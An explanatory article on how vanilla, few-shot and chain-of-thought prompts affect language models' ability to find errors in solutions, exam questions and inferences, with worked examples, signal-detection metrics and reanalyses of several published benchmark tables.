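# Vanilla, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts on error-finding tasks: when each helps, when it hurts, and how to compare models fairly

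## What is an error-finding task, and what are the three kinds of prompt?

A large language model is a program that writes a reply to a written instruction, called a prompt. In an error-finding task, the model receives a finished piece of work and must judge whether it contains a mistake. People increasingly use models this way, for example to grade a pupil's solution, review a change to a computer program, or audit another model's output. The result depends on both the model and how the prompt presents the task. Three kinds of prompt have become standard. A vanilla prompt states the task and asks for the verdict. A few-shot prompt shows a few solved examples before the real case. A chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt asks for written reasoning before the verdict.

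### Verdict, location, description

Take an invented solution to an invented school problem:

```
Problem: A bakery sells muffins at $3 each and takes 10% off
any order of 20 or more. Nadia buys 24 muffins and pays with
a $100 bill. How much change does she get?
```

Step 1: 24 muffins cost 24 × 3 = $72.
Step 2: 10% of $72 is $7.20.
Step 3: Nadia pays 72 + 7.20 = $79.20.
Step 4: Her change is 100 − 79.20 = $20.80.
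```

Step 3 adds the discount instead of taking it off. Nadia should pay $64.80 and get $35.20 back.

An evaluator can ask a model for the verdict alone (the solution is flawed), for the location of the first wrong step (step 3), or for a description of the error (the solver added the discount). Locating the error is harder than giving the verdict, if only because a guess about a four-step solution has five possible answers (one of the steps, or no error) instead of two. Describing the error is harder still. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) score all three in *MR-GSM8K*, a test built on grade-school mathematics problems, and examine a model's description only when its verdict and location are right.

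A task that asks where the error is needs a rule for steps that build on an earlier mistake. Step 4 subtracts correctly but starts from a wrong number, so one could argue either way about whether it is an error. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test that uses step-by-step mathematical solutions, avoids the question by asking only for the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of solutions to olympiad-level problems, labels every step and counts any step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong, so step 4 would also be an error under its rule.

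A reply can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, such as calling the muffin solution flawed because "24 × 3 is 74". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five datasets with expert notes on each error because most research on supervising AI systems had checked only whether a judge accepted or rejected correctly. They argue that if a judge rejects for the wrong reason, there is less reason to expect it to succeed on new cases. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the strongest models reliably separated correct equational proofs from broken ones, but did much worse when they had to explain why a proof was correct, and worse still when they also had to explain the broken ones.

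Even a plain verdict on whether a solution is flawed needs a definition of "flawed", because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 written solutions from Google's PaLM 2 model and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Of the 300 on logical deduction, 255 ended in a wrong answer but 294 contained a mistake, so at least 39 of the 45 solutions with right answers contained one. Grading by final answer alone would pass all 45. The share of flawed items, which strongly affects scores, also depends on whether steps or whole solutions are judged. In Hard2Verify, more than half of the steps Claude Sonnet 4 wrote were correct, but only 4 of its 72 complete solutions were free of error, so 94% of the solutions were flawed.

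### The four prompts, written out

A vanilla prompt for the verdict on the muffin problem could read as follows.

```
Below are a problem and a solution in numbered steps.
Decide whether the solution contains a mistake.
Answer with one word, SOUND or FLAWED.
```

(muffin problem and steps 1 to 4)

Verdict:
```

To ask for the location, the evaluator would change the third line to "Give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right."

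The few-shot version keeps the instruction and puts solved cases in front of the real one.

```
Below are problems with solutions in numbered steps.
Decide whether each solution contains a mistake.
Answer with one word, SOUND or FLAWED.

Problem: A train travels at 60 miles an hour for 3 hours.
How far does it go?
Step 1: 60 × 3 = 180.
Step 2: The train goes 180 miles.
Verdict: SOUND

Problem: Omar has 15 apples and gives 4 to each of 3 friends.
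How many does he have left?
Step 1: The friends get 4 × 3 = 12 apples.
Step 2: Omar has 15 − 12 = 5 apples left.
Verdict: FLAWED

(muffin problem and steps 1 to 4)
Verdict:
```

It has one sound example and one flawed one on purpose, since Zeng and colleagues found that the mix of examples sways the verdicts.

CoT prompts come in two forms. Zero-shot CoT only asks for reasoning:

```
Below are a problem and a solution in numbered steps.
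Decide whether the solution contains a mistake.

(muffin problem and steps 1 to 4)

Let's think step by step. Then end with one word,
SOUND or FLAWED.
```

Few-shot CoT also shows what the reasoning should look like. It is the few-shot prompt above with a line of checking before each verdict:

```
(train problem and its two steps)
Check: 60 × 3 is 180, and the question asks for miles.
Both steps hold.
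Verdict: SOUND

(apple problem and its two steps)
Check: 4 × 3 is 12, so step 1 holds. 15 − 12 is 3, not 5,
so step 2 is wrong.
Verdict: FLAWED

(muffin problem and steps 1 to 4)
Check:
```

The labels in published work do not always match these forms. The prompt that Zeng and colleagues call zero-shot tells the model to write a step-by-step evaluation before its final judgement, which makes it a zero-shot CoT prompt. Tyen and colleagues call two of their prompts "direct", but both include three solved examples, so they are few-shot prompts. Comparing the two papers by label alone would therefore be misleading.

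### Where the prompts come from

Few-shot prompting became a standard method with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and showed that a large model could learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no further training. Its "zero-shot" setting, an instruction without examples, is the vanilla prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) included written-out working in each example, and the model then wrote out its own. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) dropped the examples and showed that the sentence "Let's think step by step" was enough to get the model to reason that way.

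In an early test, Kojima and colleagues ran one GPT-3 model under all four formats on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model solved 10.4% of the problems with a vanilla prompt, 15.6% with eight examples, 40.7% with zero-shot CoT, and 48.7% with eight examples that included reasoning. These gains are for solving problems, and they may not carry over to judging somebody else's finished solution.

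A CoT reply gives its verdict within a paragraph, so an evaluator also needs a rule or a second prompt to get the verdict out, a step called answer extraction. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) treats extraction as a separate step between the reply and the score, and fits a rule to each model and dataset. Extraction can affect the score more than the prompt does. Kojima and colleagues tried two extraction phrases on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no commonsense questions. With a phrase tailored to the answer format, the vanilla prompt scored 12.7% and zero-shot CoT 54.8%. With the plain phrase "The answer is", the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%. The CoT gain, meaning accuracy with a CoT prompt minus accuracy when the model answers directly, was therefore 42 points with the tailored phrase and minus 2 with the plain one.

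All of these methods predate reasoning models, which their developers train to write out reasoning before answering, even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. With such a model, a vanilla prompt no longer means an answer without reasoning. Many other models also reason unasked, as Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*.

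### Counting right and wrong verdicts

At the verdict level every item is either flawed or sound, and the model either flags it or passes it. Five scores follow.

- Recall is the share of flawed items that the model flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
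- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.

Recall is calculated only from flawed items and the false-alarm rate only from correct ones, so the share of flawed items in a test does not affect them, but it does affect precision, F1 and accuracy.

These definitions treat "flawed" as the positive class, but Zeng and colleagues and Pandit and colleagues treat "sound" as positive. Their true negative rate is therefore recall as defined above, and the false-alarm rate is one minus their true positive rate. The "F1" in *ProcessBench* is the harmonic mean of the true positive and true negative rates, rather than of precision and recall. Pandit and colleagues use the same formula but call it Balanced F1 to avoid confusion with standard F1.

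### Sensitivity and the verdict threshold

A model that flags everything has perfect recall and no skill. To separate skill from readiness to flag, several recent papers borrow signal detection theory from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. Suppose every item gives the model some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Flawed items give more of it on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the model flags an item when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates:

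d' = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. To derive the formulas, we can set the average for sound items at 0, the average for flawed items at d', and the threshold at t, with a spread of 1 for both kinds of item. The share of sound items above the threshold then has a z value of −t, and the share of flawed items above it has a z value of d' − t. Subtracting the first z value from the second gives d'. Adding them and multiplying by −0.5 gives t − d'/2, the height of the threshold above the midpoint between the two averages. This height is c, the verdict threshold. A model with a positive c flags items less readily than one with a c of 0, and a model with a negative c flags them more readily.

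For example, a hypothetical model might have a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 with a vanilla prompt. With a chain-of-thought prompt, its recall rises to 0.80 and its false-alarm rate to 0.40.

For the vanilla prompt, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d' is about 1.10 and c is +0.29. For the CoT prompt, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so d' is again about 1.10 and c is −0.29. The model tells flawed work from sound work exactly as well as before. Only the threshold moved, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. What happens to the headline score depends on the test:

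| Share of items that are flawed | Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Vanilla | 63% | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 85% | CoT | 77% | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Vanilla | 70% | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 50% | CoT | 70% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 15% | Vanilla | 77% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 15% | CoT | 63% | 0.26 | 0.39 |

The CoT prompt scores 14 points higher in accuracy on the first test and 14 points lower on the last. If p is the share of flawed items, the change in accuracy is p times the rise in recall minus (1 − p) times the rise in the false-alarm rate. Here both rates rise by 0.20, so accuracy goes up when more than half of the items are flawed. On the balanced test, accuracy is equal, but the CoT prompt still has a higher F1.

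The 85% is realistic. Tyen and colleagues sampled their solutions so that 85% had wrong answers, to get the most mistakes out of costly human labelling. On such a test, a program that flags every item has an accuracy of 85% and beats both prompts in the table, even though it can't tell wrong solutions from right ones. Tyen and colleagues report that calling every solution wrong scores 78 on their own metric, an average F1 that weights each class by its size.

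A strict threshold can also make a model look worse than it is. In Hard2Verify, the open model Llama-3.3-70B scored 54 on balanced accuracy (the plain mean of the two rates) for single steps but only 18 on Balanced F1. Those scores imply it passed about 98% of the sound steps and flagged about 10% of the flawed ones. This gives a d' of roughly 0.9, not far below the invented model's 1.10, even though its threshold was so high that it rarely flagged anything.

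The value of z is infinite at rates of 0 and 1, so researchers adjust extreme rates before calculating d'. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of damage assessment from images, uses the common log-linear correction, which adds half a case to the flagged count and one to the total. With this correction, perfect recall gives a z of 2.3 on 50 items and 3.3 on 1,000 items, so d' is imprecise for a model with near-perfect rates. The formulas also assume that flawed and sound items have equal spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version for unequal spread. If the spread of flawed items were a quarter wider than that of sound ones, the invented model's sensitivity would be 1.02 with the vanilla prompt and 1.15 with the CoT prompt. An evaluator needs graded confidence ratings from the model to tell which assumption holds, because one pair of rates is not enough.

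*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested several prompt wordings for a model that labels errors in written reasoning. Compared with the standard prompt, a wording that directed the model to look for omissions raised the share it found by 11 points, but it also raised false positives on error-free reasoning from 20% to 50%. Measuring only the omissions found would make that wording look like an improvement.

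*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities. Five models audited recommendations, half of which contained a planted error. The study varied the account given of how carefully an assistant had checked each recommendation, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the option it described. Without the labels, accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with the most elaborate one. Recall went from 0.99 to 1.00, d' from 2.42 to 2.68, and false alarms from 0.39 to 0.60, so the models rejected more sound recommendations but were no worse at telling them from flawed ones. The exact d' values deserve little weight because there were only 19 tasks and recall was at the ceiling, but the rise in false alarms does not depend on them. Chen and colleagues note that poor sensitivity calls for a more capable model, while a misplaced threshold calls for changing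 how much evidence of an error the judge requires before it rejects.

Similar scores can mislead in the same way. On a benchmark of when to call a software tool (a different task from error-finding), Dong and colleagues found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, though one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. So when a new prompt changes a model's score, or two models score differently under the same prompt, the difference could always come from either how well a model distinguishes flawed work from sound work or how readily it flags errors.

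## What happened when the same models were given all three prompts?

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 each tested a set of models on the same items with vanilla, few-shot and CoT prompts. The models date from 2023 and 2024. In each study, asking for reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Two of the studies test error-finding, and the third tests a related task, judging whether an inference holds. Some of the papers' conclusions do not match their own tables.

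### Judging other models' answers

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CRITICBENCH*, collected 3,825 answers to questions from 15 datasets, which cover mathematics, commonsense, symbolic puzzles, code, and simple chores such as counting objects. Eight models wrote the answers. A program compared each one with the reference answer, GPT-4 reviewed the result, and people settled the disagreements. By this count 51.63% of the answers were wrong. Lin and colleagues then asked 17 models to judge the answers and calculated F1 with "wrong" as the positive class. Ten of the models have a score for every prompt:

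| Model | Vanilla | Zero-shot CoT | "Few-shot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.62 | 78.75 | 86.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.94 | 51.44 | 59.88 |
| LLaMA-2-70B chat | 67.64 | 53.20 | 59.92 |
| LLaMA-2-13B chat | 58.41 | 42.87 | 47.79 |
| LLaMA-2-7B chat | 60.47 | 46.81 | 42.31 |
| Mixtral instruct | 33.36 | 43.34 | 53.67 |
| Vicuna-33B | 23.96 | 45.64 | 51.83 |
| Vicuna-13B | 40.99 | 11.84 | 46.05 |
| Vicuna-7B | 6.45 | 11.80 | 40.56 |
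| Phi-2 | 39.04 | 24.55 | 25.78 |

The last column's label is in quotation marks because the prompt is really a few-shot CoT prompt. Each worked example contains a paragraph of reasoning before its verdict, and the prompt ends by telling the model to think step by step. The study did not test examples without reasoning.

Lin and colleagues conclude that few-shot "is always the better choice" for both judging answers and correcting them. Their results support this for correcting, where few-shot beat zero-shot CoT for all ten models. For judging, few-shot was best for only five models: GPT-4, Mixtral and the three Vicuna models. The vanilla prompt was best for the other five, by 10 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for LLaMA-2-7B chat. Zero-shot CoT scored below the vanilla prompt in judging for seven of the ten models.

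The published averages (48.19 for vanilla, 41.02 for zero-shot CoT and 50.65 for few-shot) don't show this split. The few-shot average includes five models with no vanilla score. On the ten shared models, few-shot averages 51.4, 3 points ahead of vanilla. That whole lead comes from the Vicuna models, which did very badly without examples. For the other seven, vanilla averages 58.6 and few-shot 53.6.

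The prompts also differed in wording. Both zero-shot prompts told the model to review its "previous answer" and find problems with it, although the answer was usually another model's. The few-shot prompt asked more neutrally whether the answer was correct. Such differences can matter a lot. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tested 12 differently worded prompts for finding errors in proofs on one open model, GPT-OSS 120B. Prompts that urged scepticism missed few errors but raised many false alarms, and lenient ones did the opposite. Some of the gap between the columns could therefore come from the instruction to find problems rather than from the presence or absence of examples.

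### What flagging everything would score

Lin and colleagues compare their F1 scores with a baseline of 50.80, the score of a judge that flags answers by tossing a coin. That baseline is too low, because a judge that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5163, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.5163 / 1.5163, or 68.1%. Only GPT-4's three scores and GPT-3.5's vanilla score in the table beat this. Auto-J and UltraCM, which other researchers trained specifically to critique answers, also fall short, with scores of 65.29 and 61.11.

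A judge can have skill and still have an F1 below 68.1. LLaMA-2-70B chat scored 67.64 with the vanilla prompt. A judge that flagged nearly everything would score about that, but so would one with a recall of 0.65 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, whose d' (sensitivity) is about 0.9, so F1 alone cannot distinguish them. The high vanilla scores of GPT-3.5 and the LLaMA-2 chat models may be due in good part to a low verdict threshold, especially as the prompt told them to find problems.

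For Vicuna-13B, Lin and colleagues also report how often the model flagged answers, and this is enough to work out the rest. It flagged 22.04% of answers with the vanilla prompt and 4.8% with zero-shot CoT, when 51.63% were wrong. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all wrong answers. Solving for the correct flags gives:

| Vicuna-13B | Vanilla | Zero-shot CoT |
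|---|---|---|
| Answers flagged, out of 3,825 | 843 | 184 |
| Correct flags | about 578 | about 128 |
| Recall | 29% | 6% |
| Precision | 69% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 14% | 3% |
| d' | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Criterion c | +0.81 | +1.70 |

With the CoT prompt the model flagged far fewer answers, and its flags were right about as often as before. If its sensitivity had stayed at 0.52 and only the threshold had moved, its F1 would still have dropped from 41 to about 14, close to the 11.84 it scored. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to a lack of training on critique tasks. Answer extraction may also have played a part, because only the zero-shot CoT prompt asked for the verdict in JSON, a structured data format, and a weak model could lose flags by getting the format wrong.

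Flagging every answer as wrong scores 79.9 on mathematics and 50.8 on the algorithmic tasks, because 66% of the mathematics answers were wrong and only 34% of the algorithmic ones. This difference complicates the paper's comparison between kinds of task. The average few-shot score was 48.3 on mathematics and 26.8 on the algorithmic tasks, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a weakness in judging work that depends on detail. GPT-4 scored 92.55 and 63.51, about 13 points above flagging everything in both cases. Its lead over the other models may be slightly inflated, though, because GPT-4 had helped to label the answers.

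### Looking for faulty exam questions

MMLU, long a standard test for language models, is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole set is faulty. Faulty questions are unclear, have no correct option or more than one, or have the wrong answer marked as correct. The checked questions form a new dataset, MMLU-Redux.

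They then tested whether four models could find the faulty questions by themselves, using 100 questions from each of ten subjects. Of these 1,000 questions, 152 were faulty. The models saw each question with its options and official answer, and had to reply "ok" or "not ok". The vanilla prompt forbade any reasoning. The few-shot prompt added two examples of each kind of fault. The CoT prompt, tested with and without examples, was unusual because it listed four checks to make in order but asked only for a short label for each, on a single line, without explanation.

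That makes it hard to tell what causes any gain, because the checklist also gives the model more information about what counts as a fault. This information alone can help a great deal. In *Critical or Compliant?*, models looking for flaws in written reasoning found 31% of omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with one that described the types of error. The false-alarm rate was 20% with both prompts.

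Gema and colleagues report recall, F1 and F2 for each model and prompt, averaged over the ten subjects, with "not ok" as the positive class. F2 is a variant of F1 that gives recall more weight than precision. Claude 3 Opus has its highest recall, 48.85, with few-shot CoT, but its F1 is only 24.03. With zero-shot CoT, its recall is 44.87 and its F1 is 34.68. The examples seem to have led Claude to flag more questions and to be wrong about them more often.

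The drop in F1 is a mistake in the table. The paper's appendix lists Claude's few-shot CoT scores for virology as an F1 of 0 and a recall of 77.19, which is impossible because F1 can be 0 only if the model finds no faulty questions. Each subject's F1 can be recalculated from its recall, F2 and number of faulty questions. Doing so shows that most of the F1 scores in Claude's column are listed beside the wrong subjects, and that the scores for virology (83.0) and college chemistry (34.3) are missing, with zeros averaged in instead. With those two scores restored, the average F1 is 35.8, so F1 rose slightly along with recall.

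The recall column is also wrong in the rows without CoT, where it contains precision. College mathematics has only one faulty question, so recall there must be 0 or 100, but the column lists 5.00 for Claude with the vanilla prompt. Claude flagged 20 questions, including the faulty one, so 5.00 is its precision. Other false zeros lower several more F1 averages. The table below gives the corrected scores for the three strongest models. Where the published columns are intact, the same calculation reproduces their averages exactly.

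| Model | Score | Vanilla | Zero-shot CoT | Few-shot | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | F1, published | 27.0 | 34.7 | 29.5 | 24.0 |
| | F1, corrected | 29.4 | 34.7 | 32.6 | 35.8 |
| | Recall, corrected | 49.3 | 44.9 | 38.0 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | F1, published | 22.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 31.7 |
| | F1, corrected | 26.7 | 23.0 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| | Recall, corrected | 47.4 | 28.0 | 52.6 | 46.7 |
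| GPT-4o | F1, published | 16.0 | 21.4 | 24.9 | 29.3 |
| | F1, corrected | 27.8 | 21.4 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| | Recall, corrected | 35.8 | 19.8 | 28.7 | 38.5 |

The corrections strengthen the paper's main finding, that few-shot CoT did best, since it now has the highest F1 for all three models. It also did best for the fourth and weakest model, Llama 3 70B, raising its published F1 from 8.15 with the vanilla prompt to 23.16. In the published table, zero-shot CoT raises GPT-4o's F1 by 5 points, but the corrected table shows a drop of 6. With the corrections, zero-shot CoT also lowers GPT-4 Turbo's F1 by about 4 points and raises Claude's by 5.

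Across the nine subjects other than college mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 315 questions with the vanilla prompt and 149 with zero-shot CoT. Its recall fell from 56% to 36% and its false-alarm rate from 31% to 13%. Its d' rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.80, so the lower recall came from a stricter threshold, as with Vicuna-13B. Its pooled F1 is about 36.5 for both prompts, so the 4-point loss depends on how the scores are averaged. Zero-shot CoT did improve Claude's performance, raising its recall from 50% to 54% and cutting its false-alarm rate from 18% to 13%.

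None of these methods finds errors well enough to be useful. Flagging every question would give an average F1 of 23.8, higher than either GPT model scored with zero-shot CoT. On F2, the score Gema and colleagues rely on most, flagging every question gets 38.8. Their best prompt scored 40.29, and their best result overall, from Claude with retrieved Wikipedia passages, was 41.92.

Small differences in the table mean little. College mathematics has only one faulty question, so finding or missing it changes average recall by 10 points, and econometrics and high school physics have three faulty questions each. The labels are also imperfect. Three annotators agreed almost perfectly on formal logic (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 1.0) and college chemistry (0.95), but only moderately on virology (0.67), which supplies 57 of the 152 faulty questions. *Do Large Language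 Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) rechecked 100 MMLU-Redux questions in high school mathematics and disagreed with one label, which was an expert's mistake. High school mathematics is one of the cleanest subjects, though, so labels in other subjects may be less reliable.

Newer audits look for faulty questions without asking a model for a verdict. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses the statistics behind standardised tests to pick out suspicious questions. Of the questions the method flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) uses the probabilities models assign to the answer options. On 373 questions from MMLU-Redux, its signals found between two and four of the nine faulty ones, so the paper recommends them only for deciding which questions people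 should check first.

### Judging whether an inference holds

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) is the largest of the three comparisons, with 28 models. Each item asks whether a conclusion follows from a generalisation that allows exceptions, and none contains a planted mistake. For example, from "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", one may reasonably infer that Tweety flies, unless one also learns that Tweety doesn't. With the vanilla prompt, the model could reply only "yes" or "no", so it had no room to reason. Models are scored on accuracy, and random guessing would average 50%.

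For the 18 models that scored above 75% with the vanilla prompt, zero-shot CoT lowered accuracy by 11.14 points on average. Fourteen of the 18 lost accuracy, but the losses varied widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 0.33 points, while Llama 2 Chat 70B lost 41.52. Excluding the three models with the largest losses, all older open models, the average loss is 5.6 points. The ten weaker models gained 9 points on average, mostly because two Code Llama models had started far below chance.

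Few-shot examples helped the weaker models most. All ten improved, by an average of 15 points, while the 18 stronger models gained less than 2 points on average. Among the stronger models, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o gained 16.27 points, while Claude 3 Opus lost 6.81. Opus had almost no room to improve because it had scored 96.51% with the vanilla prompt. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 89.03% with the vanilla prompt and lost 0.66 points with few-shot examples, so a result for one version of GPT-4o may not hold for a version released three months later.

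Kirkpatrick and Sterken read three models' wrong CoT answers to see what went wrong. Some replies treated "Birds fly" as "All birds fly", so that any exception refuted it. Others required the conclusion to follow with certainty, although the task was only to judge whether it was reasonable. Some rejected a generalisation because too few cases fitted it. Others reasoned well but then gave a verdict that contradicted their reasoning. Kirkpatrick and Sterken suggest that the models may overthink, fail to fully grasp the concepts involved, or both.

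Part of the loss could also come from CoT making models less willing to answer "yes". The right answer is "yes" for 12 of the 15 inference patterns behind these scores, so a model that always said "yes" would get about 80%. Four of the 18 "stronger" models scored about that or less with the vanilla prompt, including two Llama 2 Chat models with 79.90% and 78.07%. With CoT, those two fell to 38.87% and 36.55%, well below the 50% or so expected from random guessing. Scores that low suggest that they had gone from mostly saying "yes" to mostly saying "no", as one would expect if reasoning led them to demand certainty. The same shift cannot account for the losses of models such as GPT-4, which scored 93.52% without CoT and so could clearly tell good inferences from bad ones.

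The exam-question study and the inference study both tested GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and zero-shot CoT had opposite effects on each model in the two studies. On the exam questions, it lowered GPT-4o's F1 by about 6 points and raised Claude 3 Opus's by 5. On the inferences, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 17.44 points (5 for the August version) and lowered Claude 3 Opus's by 7.64. Whether CoT helps thus depends on the task as well as the model, so a result from one kind of judgement is a poor guide to another.

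### What newer comparisons have found

*THEMIS* (2026) is the closest match among recent work. It tests whether models can detect fraud in scientific papers, such as copied or AI-generated parts of figures. It tried few-shot and CoT prompts on GPT-5 and the weaker Llama 4 Maverick. Few-shot examples helped with some kinds of fraud and hurt with others, perhaps because the models looked for whatever the examples showed. CoT helped both models, Llama more than GPT-5, and did better here than in either of the 2024 error-finding studies. But the task relies on images and the comparison covered only two models, so the result doesn't show that newer models generally benefit from CoT.

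Results on related tasks are still mixed. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) asked models to recognise which algorithm a piece of code implements. Examples added 4 to 8 points. CoT lowered the scores of the GPT and Llama models below their baselines and raised Mixtral's, though by less than examples did. Two years earlier, Lin and colleagues found that CoT moved scores in the same directions for GPT, LLaMA-2 chat and Mixtral. In *Qiskit QuantumKatas* (2026), 16 recent models wrote programs for quantum computers. On average they solved 55.4% of the tasks with a vanilla prompt, 57.8% with five examples and 56.3% with CoT. Only three did best with CoT, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, and the gains were 4 points or less. With CoT, the code also often used variables that the model had introduced only in its reasoning,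 an error that can't occur when the answer is just a verdict.

*AbductionBench* (2026), which tests reasoning to the best explanation, found that CoT improved the scores of four of eight current models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The largest gain was 0.102 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the largest loss only 0.015, so using CoT carried little risk there. Examples with reasoning are riskier now. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) found that they significantly lowered the scores of models specialised for reasoning, so few-shot CoT's lead on the exam questions might not hold today.

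CoT still produces large gains when a model has to solve mathematics problems. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) measured gains of 54 to 68 points on two sets of mathematics problems, but at most 4.6 points on MMLU and a set of science questions. None of the judging tasks above shows a gain as large as those on mathematics for a model that started above chance.

CoT doesn't always make a judge stricter about what it flags, either. Vicuna-13B and GPT-4 Turbo flagged much less with a CoT prompt, but most models flagged more in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Reasoning Approaches for Error Detection in Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026), which asked them whether programs that run on a blockchain were vulnerable. With prompts that asked for reasoning, recall often reached 95% to 99%, and precision usually fell.

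## When does checking step by step find more errors, and when does it raise false alarms?

A CoT prompt tends to make the judge write more before its verdict and work through the solution one step at a time. BIG-Bench Mistake, the set of 2,186 solutions in which Tyen and colleagues marked the first mistake, can be used to study these two changes separately.

The solutions come from five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects that people swap, working out an order from clues (logical deduction), multi-step arithmetic, and closing a string of brackets in the right order (Dyck languages). Tyen and colleagues chose tasks that PaLM 2 did badly on and where mistakes are hard to dispute. At least three annotators without special expertise read each solution in the first four tasks, with almost perfect agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.98 or higher, where 1 is complete agreement).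 A program labelled most of the bracket solutions. A model that scores low on this set is therefore missing mistakes that ordinary readers could see.

### Three ways to check the same solution

The study compared three methods. All of them put three worked examples in the prompt.

- One verdict per solution. The model reads the whole solution and gives the number of the first wrong step, or "No" if there is none.
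- One verdict per step. The model sees the solution up to a given step and says whether that step is correct, yes or no. A program repeats this for every step and takes the first "No" as the location of the mistake.
- Reasoning per step. The procedure is the same, but the model writes out a check before each yes or no.

The model succeeds on a flawed solution only if it names exactly the right step, and on a sound one only if it flags nothing. On a ten-step solution, the first method, a single verdict, takes one call to the model, and the second and third take ten each. The third differs from the second only in adding reasoning.

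GPT-4 was the best of the five models. Averaged over the five tasks, it scored 39.80% with one verdict per solution, 52.87% with one verdict per step, and 43.40% with reasoning per step. Those averages hide very different results by task, and by whether the solution was flawed:

| Task (average steps) | GPT-4's success on | One verdict per solution | One verdict per step | Reasoning per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
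| Word sorting (11.7) | flawed solutions | 28.2% | 39.5% | 30.8% |
| | sound solutions | 88.2% | 82.4% | 58.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects (5.4) | flawed solutions | 59.1% | 62.7% | 92.3% |
| | sound solutions | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Logical deduction (8.3) | flawed solutions | 39.5% | 67.0% | 10.5% |
| | sound solutions | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Multi-step arithmetic (5.0) | flawed solutions | 41.6% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
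| | sound solutions | 53.2% | 46.8% | 27.4% |
| Dyck languages (24.5) | flawed solutions | 7.4% | 40.8% | 43.9% |
| | sound solutions | 98.4% | 78.6% | 13.8% |

Between 79% and 98% of the solutions in each task are flawed, so overall accuracy depends mostly on accuracy on flawed solutions (the "flawed" row). For Dyck languages, reasoning lowered GPT-4's overall accuracy by only about 3 points (from 44.33 to 41.00), even though the share of sound solutions it passed fell from 79% to 14%.

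### Shuffled objects and logical deduction

Reasoning about each step helped most on the shuffled objects task. GPT-4's overall accuracy rose from 65.33% to 90.67%, though it raised about one more false alarm among 40 error-free solutions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 1.67% to 19.00%, and PaLM 2's from 28.00% to 55.67%. To check these solutions, a model has to track who holds what after each swap, and writing that down clearly helps.

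On logical deduction, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 67.67% to 10.33% with step-by-step reasoning. This task accounts for all of GPT-4's average loss from reasoning, since its average accuracy on the other four tasks rose slightly, from 49.2% to 51.7%. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 also fell on logical deduction, by 16 and 26 points.

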